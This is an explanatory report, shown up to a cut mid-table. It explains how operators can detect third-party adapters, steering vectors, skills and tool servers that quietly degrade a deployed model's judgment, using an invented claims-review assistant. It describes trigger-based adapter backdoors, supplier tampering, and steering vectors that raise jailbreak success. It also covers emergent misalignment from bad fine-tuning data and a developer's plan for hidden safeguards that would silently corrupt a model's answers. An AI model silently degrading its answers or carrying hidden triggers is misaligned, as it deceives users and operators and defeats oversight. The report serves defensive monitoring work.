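# How operators can detect that third-party add-ons have degraded a deployed AI model's judgment

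## What are add-ons, and what does it mean for one to degrade a model's judgment?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies build these models into products that answer customers, read documents and recommend decisions. They usually attach parts from other suppliers, such as files that adapt the model to a trade, packages of instructions, or programs that fetch records. An add-on is anything a third party supplies that changes a deployed model's weights, internal activity, instructions or inputs. The operator is the organisation that runs the model in a product and is responsible for its results.

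Many add-on failures are easy to notice, such as a tool timing out or the output turning to gibberish. It is harder to notice when an add-on worsens the model's judgment but the product still runs smoothly. Judgment here means the quality of a model's reasoning and decisions, including how well it notices errors, weighs evidence and recognizes when it is unsure.

### How a model produces an answer

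A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and then stay the same from one question to the next. When text comes in, the program turns it into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights and passes on the result. These intermediate numbers, called activations, differ for every input. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that, after the last layer, a final step converts the last token's representation into a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

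*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one such step. The text so far is "The dog chased", and the toy vocabulary has three words. The model's last layer gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. The following formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The symbol τ stands for the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. At a temperature of 1, "cat" has a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. Halving the temperature raises "cat" to about 0.86, and doubling it lowers "cat" to about 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from its own scores.)

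Picking the token is a separate step, called sampling. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how common serving software does this. A pseudorandom generator starts from a number called the seed and produces a value for each token, and that value determines the choice. The same probabilities and seed always produce the same token. If either changes, the text may change, and an operator who rents a model from a provider may control neither.

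The same arithmetic shows why damage can be hard to notice. Suppose an add-on lowers the score of "cat" by 1.0 and changes no other score. "Cat" and "ball" now have equal probabilities of about 0.42. Every draw still produces an ordinary English word, so no single draw looks wrong. In a real answer, the change also affects later tokens, because the model computes each token from the text before it. If the model writes "excluded" early in a claim review where "covered" was the better word, it will usually go on to justify the exclusion in well-written paragraphs.

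Chance alone produces some of this variation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists it among the barriers to monitoring. Agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling tools. According to earlier NIST work cited in the report, an agent given exactly the same task twice may return different results.

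### Where add-ons act: a claims-review assistant

An imaginary insurer uses an AI assistant that reads a claim file and recommends payment, refusal or referral to a human handler. The assistant runs on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and has five add-ons from outside suppliers.

One add-on is an adapter, a small set of extra weights, usually of a type called LoRA, that the serving software adds to the model's own. The supplier trained it on insurance documents so that the assistant would handle policy wording better. Another is a steering vector, a fixed direction that the software adds to the model's activations as it runs, which shifts the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The insurer uses it to give letters to customers a warmer tone. Both add-ons can affect every token the assistant produces.

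The other three work through text. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. The insurer's skill explains how to check a water-damage claim. The last two add-ons are tool servers, which are programs with functions that the model can call. One looks up policy terms and the other estimates repair costs. Each tool server adds text in two places. Its maker's description of each function goes into the model's instructions, and the output of each call goes into the inputs the model reasons from. "Plugin" is a looser word for a supplier's package that may contain skills, tool connections or both, and each part acts in the same place as it would outside the package.

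This classification matters because an operator who checks one place learns nothing about the others. The insurer can confirm that its model file is byte-for-byte identical to the one it approved while the repair-cost server returns last year's prices. Add-ons also affect the model at different times. The skill's instructions take effect only when the agent loads them, so a test without water-damage claims provides little evidence about them. The repair-cost server's estimates reach the model only when it calls the server, but the server's function descriptions are already among the model's instructions and can influence an answer without a call.

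The insurer has a test set of 500 past claims with agreed answers, and the assistant gets 425 of them (85%) right. The insurer approved the system in that state, so this result is the baseline for comparing later measurements.

The insurer is invented, but real insurers also rely on suppliers. According to the *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, insurers in the EU build most of their AI systems in-house, but a high proportion have bought off-the-shelf components or developed systems with outside firms. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), addressed to national supervisors, states that insurers are ultimately responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they develop with third parties. Where a supplier's intellectual property rights block inspection, EIOPA suggests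 contract clauses, external audits, or the insurer's own testing and monitoring. The Opinion interprets existing law and adds no new duties. It excludes systems that the EU's AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk. In insurance, the high-risk class covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an assistant that reviews household claims would ordinarily come under the Opinion.

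### When answers stay fluent and decisions get worse

An add-on subtly degrades a model's judgment when it makes the model's decisions worse, on average or in particular cases, while the answers stay fluent and no component reports an error.

The repair-cost server could cause the first kind of harm by leaving tax out of its estimates, so that the assistant recommends slightly low payments on nearly every claim. An adapter might cause the second kind by making the model overlook one exclusion clause, but only when a certain contractor's name appears on the invoice. A feature of the input that switches on hidden behaviour in this way is called a trigger. Such damage is hard to see in an average score, because a fault that affects only ten of the 500 test tasks can lower the score by at most two percentage points.

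"Worse than they would otherwise have been" can mean worse than before or worse than without the add-on, and the two comparisons can give different results. The insurer measured its 85% baseline with all five add-ons in place. If the steering vector was already lowering that score by three points, comparing later scores with the baseline won't reveal the loss. The insurer would have to run the model with the vector switched off to find it.

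Operators have even less to compare against in live use. A wrong recommendation on a claim may surface months later, through an appeal or an audit, or never. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with more than 250 participants, and in both they found complaints that practitioners lacked reliable reference answers for deployed systems. They cite research that describes such answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Workshop participants also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds for deviation that would trigger a review. The report describes these problems but doesn't offer methods for solving them.

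### Accuracy, calibration and caution

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the recommendations that a well-calibrated assistant makes with 90% confidence are correct. Caution covers safe behaviour, such as asking for a missing survey report, referring a claim above the assistant's authority, or ignoring an instruction hidden in an uploaded invoice. An add-on can damage any one of these without damaging the other two.

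A loss of calibration can let more errors through without changing the test score. Suppose the assistant gets 75 of the 500 tasks wrong, for a score of 85%. It reports low confidence on 50 of those 75, so a human handler reviews them, and the other 25 errors go through. An add-on then raises the assistant's stated confidence on all tasks. The assistant still gets 75 wrong and scores 85%, but only 10 of the errors now reach a handler, and 65 go through.

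A loss of caution can even improve the score. Suppose the test set marks every referral wrong, and the approved assistant referred 20 claims that it could not settle from the file. An add-on that suppresses referrals makes it guess on those 20. If half the guesses are right, the score rises to 87%, although the system is less safe. Accuracy can also fall without a loss of caution. An assistant that misreads more policies but still flags uncertain claims will send more files to handlers, which takes up staff time but shows the operator that something has changed.

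EIOPA asks insurers to measure performance with metrics suited to the system, such as accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases that a system finds). Neither metric would detect the loss of calibration described above. An operator that wants to protect all three properties has to measure each one.

### What an operator can inspect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It lists mistakes among the problems that effective monitoring can catch, but warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood. The amount of evidence available depends on the operator's access.

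| Access | What the operator can inspect | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| API access only (the model runs on a provider's machines) | Prompts, answers, response times; token probabilities if the provider returns them | Weights, activations, and any adapter or steering on the provider's side |
| Own hosting of open weights | All of the above, with full probabilities; model and adapter files, steering vectors, activations, sampling settings | The supplier's training data and methods |
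| Control of the tool layer | Skill files, tool descriptions, every tool call and tool output | Code and data behind a tool server that someone else runs |

An operator with either of the other two kinds of access may also control the tool layer. The imaginary insurer hosts its own model and controls its tool layer, which is about as much access as an operator can have, but it still cannot see what data the adapter's supplier used. That gap may matter. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Because the exercise was about a hidden objective, it is only indirect evidence about add-ons that impair reasoning. Workshop participants also raised the more familiar problem that they could not see what third-party applications would do with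 their data or tell how far to trust them.

The most specific official text on what operators should check is EN 304 223, a standard on the security of AI systems that ETSI, the European standards body, published in December 2025. It requires "System Operators", the organisations that deploy or maintain an AI system, to keep an inventory of their assets and how these connect, assess the risks of any external component, re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, and log what the system and its users do. It also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) for the model components they pass on.

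The provisions closest to covering quiet damage are weaker. Operators *should* analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, such as that caused by data drift or poisoned data. They should monitor internal states where this helps against security threats, which an operator with only API access cannot do. They should also track performance over time for sudden or gradual changes, but only those "that could affect security". If an assistant begins to underpay honest claims by a few per cent, that change does not obviously qualify.

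### Chance, a fault or tampering

Suppose the insurer repeats its test and the assistant gets 405 of 500 tasks right, or 81%. The result could be due to chance, because sampling varies from run to run, and a fresh set of 500 claims would add variation from the claims themselves. It could also be due to a fault, meaning an accidental impairment. The adapter may belong to an older version of the model, an update may have dropped a step from the skill, or the policy server may have started swapping day and month in its dates. The fault may also lie outside the add-ons, for example in the serving software. Finally, the result could be due to tampering, meaning deliberate impairment by a supplier, one of its employees or an intruder in its systems.

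Figures from live use are harder to interpret than test scores because the work changes. After a storm, the assistant sees more difficult claims and gets more of them wrong, even though none of its components has got worse. A fixed test set avoids this problem because its cases stay the same.

A fault and an act of tampering can produce the same symptom, but official guidance tends to treat them separately. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, placing whether a system continues to work as intended under functionality, and attacks and misuse under security. If an operator assigns these two categories to different teams, one may see the drop in quality while the other knows that the adapter's supplier has had a break-in. EIOPA likewise asks for metrics that reveal drift in one paragraph and for resilience against "unauthorised third parties" in another. A supplier that the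 insurer chose, and that deliberately weakens its own product, fits neither description well.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, does not cover this case. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and it defines incidents as significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. That definition excludes tampered add-ons, because an adversary is behind them, and gradual loss of quality, because it involves no significant action. These documents give an operator whose score has dropped from 85% to 81% little guidance on how to tell which of the three explanations is right. Some workshop participants told NIST that they did not know what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly.

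## How can an adapter or a steering vector impair reasoning without an obvious sign?

An adapter and a steering vector both alter the activations that pass from one layer of a model to the next. The later layers process the altered activations as usual. Nothing checks whether the activations make sense, so no error message appears when they do not.

### The two formulas

Each layer contains several weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers that the layer multiplies its input by. A LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) changes such a matrix as follows:

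$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*W* is the original matrix, and *W'* is the one the model uses once the adapter is attached. The supplier trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose narrow dimension is the rank, *r*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, *A* and *B* together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so the software can add the two. The constant α comes with the adapter, and the fraction α/*r* sets how strongly the adapter acts. If a configuration file gives α as 64 where the supplier meant 32, the change to *W* doubles, but the adapter still loads normally.

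The formula for a steering vector is shorter:

$$h' = h + m\,v$$

Here *h* is the activation at one layer for one token, a list of several thousand numbers. The steering vector *v* is a list of the same length, and the multiplier *m* sets its strength. A common way to compute *v* is contrastive activation addition (CAA). The supplier runs the model on pairs of examples that differ in one trait, such as a warm and a cold reply to the same customer, and averages the differences between their activations. A negative *m* pushes the model away from the trait.

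*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats adapters and steering vectors as the same kind of intervention, because each adds something to a layer's output. A steering vector adds the same *mv* whatever the text, while an adapter adds (α/*r*)*BAh*, which depends on the activation *h*. For example, if activations have two numbers, *A* is the row (1, 0), *B* is the column (0, 1) and α/*r* is 0.5, the adapter adds (0, 1) for the activation (2, 3) and nothing for (0, 3). An adapter can therefore barely affect how the model handles most claims and alter only its handling of those that match a pattern in *A*, such as a certain contractor's name. A steering vector alone cannot select inputs this way.

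### Why more strength does more damage

Training fits a model's later layers to the activations that ordinary text produces. Xu and colleagues assume that these activations lie in or near a small region of the possible values. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, and *m* sets how far. The activation stays close to the region when *m* is small, but a large *m* moves it to values that the later layers were not trained on, so they decode it unreliably.

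To test this, they varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight changes on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured how strongly each model favoured an answer with the trait over an answer with its opposite. They also measured how much probability the model gave to the two answers together, as a sign that it was still doing the task. The preference for the trait at first rose roughly in proportion to *m*, then flattened. The probability of a valid answer was highest near *m* = 0 and fell in both directions. They modelled that fall with a curve:

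$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

*D* is the share of the model's competence that remains, *m*₀ is the strength at which the line meets the familiar region, and *L* and *p* set how quickly competence falls beyond that point. With the invented values *m*₀ = 0, *L* = 4 and *p* = 1, *D* is 0.8 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 4. The fitted curves accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most settings. Because the full curve has three adjustable numbers on each side of zero, the close fit is better evidence for the shape of the decline than for the proposed explanation.

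Strong steering is usually easy to notice. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of public figures, at strengths from 1 to 20. They compared the results with those of two models that were only prompted to behave that way, using an AI judge to score the answers from 0 to 100. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while the prompted models averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. Many steered answers were repetitive or wandered off the question, which an operator would see by reading a few of them.

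Relevance and coherence fell steadily as the steering strength rose, while the target trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded. A supplier who tunes a vector for the strongest trait will therefore tend to choose a moderate strength, where the answers still read well and any damage is harder to see. The study covers only one steered model and one layer, and other layers might have given better results.

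### How steering can redirect attention

A model uses attention to determine how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another called a key for each earlier token. The more closely a key matches the query, the higher that token's score. The model then turns these scores into weights with the same formula that turns next-token scores into probabilities, and draws most of its information from the tokens with the largest weights.

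Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering vectors that act on the queries. Such a vector changes the score of each earlier token *j* by

$$\Delta s_j = \frac{m\,(v\cdot k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *k*ⱼ is the token's key, *v·k*ⱼ measures how well the key lines up with the steering vector, and *d* is the length of the key. If every score moved by the same amount, the weights would not change. The keys differ, however, so some tokens gain attention at the expense of others.

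Suppose the claims assistant is reading a policy in which the word "excluded" has an attention score of 3 and ten unimportant tokens each have a score of 0. "Excluded" receives 67% of the attention. A steering vector that lowers its score by 1 and raises each of the others by 0.5 cuts that share to 31%.

Luo and colleagues found that real attention is similarly concentrated. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of it. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more of it. In one arithmetic problem, the steered model wrote that the price of a pizza "is not provided", although it was in the question. An insurer could easily mistake this kind of error for caution, for example if its assistant asked for a survey report that was already in the file.

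Llama 3.1 8B normally solved 75.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. It solved 22.5% with query steering at the strength that best produced the target behaviours, and 14.0% with CAA vectors. When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of the query vectors that pulled attention away from important tokens, the score recovered to 66.6% and the vectors kept more than 95% of their intended effect. This is good evidence that redirected attention caused most of the loss under query steering. Its contribution under CAA is harder to tell, because a CAA vector changes queries, keys and everything downstream of them at once.

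Steering can also impair a model more on long texts than on short ones. In another test, the model was steered to put its answers in quotation marks and asked to find facts planted in texts of different lengths. It found 99.5% of them in texts of 1,000 tokens but only 72.6% in texts of 16,000 tokens, compared with 97.8% for the unsteered model at the longer length. The insurer's warm-tone vector could pass a test on short letters and still cause the assistant to miss a clause in a long claim file.

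### Damage outside the tests that the supplier ran

A careful supplier would choose a steering strength that leaves the model's other abilities intact. Raj (2026) examined how well that works in *How Far Can You Steer?* by steering seven behaviours up and down in each of four open-weight models, which gave 56 cases. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the behaviours included refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

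For each case, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the loss on three tests within a set limit. The tests were MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). Raj then fixed that strength and repeated the measurements on new questions. A strength passed if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

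| Permitted loss on each test | Cases with a usable setting | Settings that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Raj warns that some failures at the 1-point budget may reflect measurement uncertainty rather than real harm. The results outside the three protected tests are more worrying. With the settings chosen for a 3-point budget, GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the test could not reliably show which settings were harmful. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and the decline grew as the strength rose.

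Even the intended effect did not always appear when the models wrote freely. Raj had chosen the settings using questions with two possible answers. An AI judge, which Raj did not check against human ratings, scored hallucination in the free writing from 0 to 4. The unsteered models averaged 1.86, while steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both gave about 2.08. An insurer that bought a vector to reduce invented facts could end up with slightly more of them.

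### Damage to caution

A vector can also weaken a model's refusals without changing its knowledge scores. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) applied CAA vectors for nine traits to six models with 3 to 32 billion weights and tried two simple jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Depending on the trait, steering raised the jailbreak success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised it. Without jailbreak wording, the changes were typically below 15 points.

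Li and colleagues report that scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, remained "virtually unchanged". Their detailed results support this best for the Qwen models with 3, 14 and 32 billion weights, whose MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5, 3.2 and 1.5 points. But Llama 2 7B lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU, and Qwen2.5 7B gained up to 12.3. Gemma 7B scored 22% without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so its score had almost no room to fall. For all four Qwen models, the TriviaQA scores were identical to one decimal place with every vector tested. This is surprising because steering changed their MMLU scores, and it may not have taken effect in the TriviaQA test.

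Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations that is closely linked to refusal. Jailbreaks were more successful when a steering vector pointed against this direction and less successful when it pointed along it. Removing the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction reduced their average effect on jailbreaks by about 15 to 25% in the five larger models, so the overlap accounts for part of the problem.

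In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had an AI judge score every answer on 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal. They kept the steering below the strength at which the text began to break down, so the side effects they measured were in fluent answers. Each vector significantly changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007.

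Most of this variation followed one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Other effects were less intuitive. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, which limits how well it can predict such effects. Similarity explained at most 23% of the side effects. Ong and colleagues had more success with a method that estimates how a vector's effect spreads through the layers. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of the major side effects it flagged. The method needs the model's weights, so an operator with only API access cannot use it.

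The two groups disagree about the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to it did not predict the vector's effect on refusal. However, they scored refusal in answers to ordinary and borderline requests, while Li and colleagues measured jailbreak success, using nine traits and mostly different models, so both findings could hold in their own settings. Either way, an operator should not treat low similarity to the refusal direction as proof that a vector is safe.

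### Why the steering results differ so much

The results of these studies range from a collapse in arithmetic performance to almost no change in academic knowledge. Much of this variation reflects differences in what the researchers did and measured.

| Study | Where and how strongly they steered | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Query vectors in every layer, at the strength with the greatest effect on behaviour | Arithmetic problems | 75.2% fell to 22.5% |
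| Bas and Novak | One layer, strengths from 1 to 20 | Relevance of free text | 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 with prompting |
| Raj | One layer per behaviour, with strength limited by three tests | Arithmetic problems | Average loss of 10.24 points |
| Li and colleagues | One layer, strengths up to 1.5 | Academic knowledge and jailbreaks | Knowledge mostly held; jailbreak success rose by up to 57 points |
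| Ong and colleagues | One layer, with strength kept below the point of breakdown | 67 behaviours in free text | 22 to 33 side effects per vector |

The strengths in the table can't be compared directly. A multiplier of 1.5 on a long vector can move an activation further than a multiplier of 3 on a short one, and typical activations differ in size between layers and models. Raj therefore also reports the size of the added vector relative to a typical activation at that layer. This ratio is more useful to request from a supplier than *m* alone.

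A small loss of accuracy per step can become a large loss on long reasoning. If an arithmetic problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it solves about 82% of such problems. If steering lowers the per-step rate to 95%, it solves about 60%. This may help explain why GSM8K scores fell more in Raj's study than scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where each question requires only one choice.

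Effects also vary between inputs in the same set-up. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in which a tiny change to the steering vector causes a large change in the model's behaviour. These directions made up 1 to 5% of a typical CAA vector, measured by squared length. Steering along them alone moved the behaviour the wrong way on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. Removing them from the vector improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested, although the cleaned vector still pointed in almost the same direction as the original. Two vector files can therefore look nearly identical but differ in how reliably they work.

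### What narrow training does to other abilities

There is less evidence on adapters. Luo and colleagues compared their steering vectors with a LoRA adapter trained to produce the same behaviours. With the adapter, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 29.0% on GSM8K, from 66.3% to 38.5% on ARC-Challenge, and from 70.5% to 52.6% on HellaSwag. The losses grew as they trained the adapter on more data.

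These are severe losses in subjects that the training did not cover. The figures come from one model and from adapters trained for traits such as power-seeking, so an adapter trained on insurance policies might do less harm or none. But they show that an adapter can produce its intended behaviour while basic reasoning gets much worse. An insurer that tests its adapter only on policy wording would not detect that decline.

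Training on a narrow task can also make a model less cautious on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-27B on examples of insecure code. They then gave it harmful requests in 16 categories, most of them unrelated to programming. The retrained model gave harmful and coherent answers more often than the original model, which almost never did.

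Next, they averaged the difference between the activations of the retrained and original models and added the result to the original model as a steering vector. This made harmful answers even more frequent. The answers also contained less stray code than the retrained model's, which removed a clue that something was wrong. Vectors derived from training on bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similar effect.

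All of this training data was deliberately bad, so the experiments are more relevant to tampering and careless data selection than to a well-made trade adapter. Without the supplier's data, the insurer cannot easily tell whether the adapter it bought was tampered with, trained on carelessly chosen data, or well made. Cao and colleagues measured harmful answers and Luo and colleagues measured accuracy, neither of which would reveal a loss of calibration.

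### The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that it was using methods of this kind to limit one of its own products. Although Anthropic was the model's provider and not a third party, the disclosure shows that a company considered these methods practical for quietly reducing a deployed model's usefulness on chosen subjects.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use together with Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model for a small group of vetted partners. The *System Card* for the two versions, published on 9 June 2026, originally described safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, for example to design training infrastructure or specialised chips. The safeguards would be invisible to the user and would limit the model's effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient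 fine-tuning (PEFT)" (quoted in Willison, 2026). PEFT is the family of methods that includes LoRA. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

An operator would have had little chance of noticing. A random sample of 500 requests from all of Fable 5's traffic would have had about a 14% chance of including even one affected request. A test set made up of insurance claims would probably have contained none. An evaluator who asked about chip design and received a poor answer could not have known whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard had intervened.

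Anthropic said it wanted the restriction partly because its model could speed up AI development by companies without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping those most willing to break the rules. These reasons explain why it wanted a restriction, but not why users should be unaware of it. Willison found the justification "pretty science-fiction" and objected to a model that silently corrupted its replies to serve its maker's goals.

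According to the current version of the system card, early prototypes of the safeguards caused "repeated reasoning failures" in deployed copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic compared these failures to "answer thrashing", a behaviour it had documented in an earlier model, and said that they led to signs of apparent distress. It tracked such signs during development, using the model's outward behaviour and measurements of its internal activity. With the launched version of the safeguards, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without them. This doesn't show that the model's reasoning was unharmed, because the safeguards were meant to limit its effectiveness. But it suggests that a developer can refine an impairment until its most noticeable symptom disappears.

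Anthropic dropped the hidden safeguards within two days. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported the reversal on 11 June, and Willison attributed it to widespread outrage among researchers. The system card's changelog entry for that day records the replacement. In Anthropic's own apps, a restricted request now goes to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees a notice. API operators receive a refusal with a stated reason by default. They can choose to have the request passed to the less capable model instead, and the response then records the switch.

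The cybersecurity safeguards, which were visible from the start, show how useful such a record can be. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88%. Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, which probably explains the gap.

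## How can plugins, skills and tool outputs impair reasoning while the model stays the same?

Plugins, skills and tool servers change the text a model processes and leave its weights the same, whereas adapters and steering vectors change how the model processes text. Operators who inspect the model after adding a plugin, skill or tool server will therefore find nothing wrong with it.

### The path of a tool call

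Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in late 2024. A program called a harness runs the model and passes text between it and the servers. *Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic exchange. The model calls a tool, receives text or data, and continues reasoning with that material in its context, which is all the text it is currently working from.

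Suppose a customer of the imaginary insurer claims for a kitchen floor damaged by a leak. The assistant's context already contains the function descriptions, including one for looking up policy terms. The model decides whether to call a function, which one to call and what inputs to send. It writes a call containing the policy number and the topic "water damage". The harness sends this to the policy server, which runs its own code and returns several clauses. The harness adds the clauses to the context, and the model then compares them with the surveyor's report.

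An add-on's description may fill the context with irrelevant text or point the model to the wrong function. The text it returns may be outdated, wrong or incomplete, or may contain an instruction that does not suit the assistant's situation. The model may then accept a result it should have checked.

Skills reach the model in a similar way. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness first shows the model only each skill's name and a short description, then loads the full instructions when the model requests them. A skill can therefore do harm when the model loads it for the wrong task, and a good skill is useless if the model never loads it.

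### Irrelevant text

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models operate a desktop computer when they can also call 158 tools. The software normally listed only the tools relevant to the application in use. When it listed all 158, the success rate of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Jia and colleagues attribute the fall to the length of the descriptions, which they say made the model less likely to use tools. Shuffling the shorter list also changed the success rate, raising it from 20.5% to 22.7%, so length may not explain all of the five-point fall.

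Irrelevant skills can also lower a model's performance. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times on each of 84 tasks. It solved 51.2% with skills experts had chosen for the tasks. When the researchers added distracting skills from a public collection, the rate fell to 43.5%, even though the useful skills were still available. The share of runs in which the model loaded all the useful skills fell from 49% to 31%.

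In the most realistic condition, the models had to search the public collection, which no longer contained the expert-chosen skills. Claude then solved 38.4% of the tasks, only 3.0 points more than with no skills. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than without skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models, but with 84 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) adds that choosing the right skill does not guarantee success, and that a related but unintended skill sometimes helps.

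### Instructions that do not fit the task

A skill can be relevant and generally correct but still lead the model to ignore what the user asked for. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to write four files to a folder named "ci". Without a skill, the agent did this and passed all 16 checks. The skill being tested contained a template for almost the same kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different folder. With the skill loaded, the agent used that folder and failed 14 of the 16 checks.

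The insurer's water-damage skill could cause the same kind of error. If its worked example deducts an excess of €250, the assistant might deduct €250 from a claim even when the policy sets the excess at €500.

A skill can also recommend a method that the model cannot carry out. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam-scheduling task that allowed several methods. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved it in all three runs without skills. The skills favoured integer programming, a demanding form of mathematical optimisation, and with them the model ran out of time in all three runs. GPT-5.5 solved the task every time with the same skills and harness. In one of those runs its optimisation program also stopped early, but the model switched to a simpler method.

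### Error messages written for developers

When a tool call fails, the server's error message becomes part of the model's context. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 of these messages from the source code of 150 widely used MCP servers. AI agents labelled them using a written codebook. Nearly all the messages described what had gone wrong, and 949 also included instructions for what the caller should do next.

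About half of these next steps (477) were right only under conditions that the server could not detect, such as whether the caller had a terminal or was logged in. The problem was worst for login and other credential errors, where 62 of 67 next steps required a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. An agent that can only call tools cannot do these things, though a human developer can. For rate limits, which cap how many calls a service accepts in a given time, 20 of 30 next steps were to wait and retry, but none specified which call to repeat.

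To measure the effect, Xu and Wu took tasks from an existing test of tool use, made one tool call fail, and resumed from the same saved point with different error texts. They built 168 scenarios covering seven types of failure and ran five OpenAI models three times on each text. The agents had no terminal, clock or browser. A task counted as recovered if the agent still reached the correct final state.

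| Failure | What the agent read | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login | The cause alone | 82% |
| | The cause and a terminal command to run | 45% |
| | The cause and the name of the login tool | 84% |
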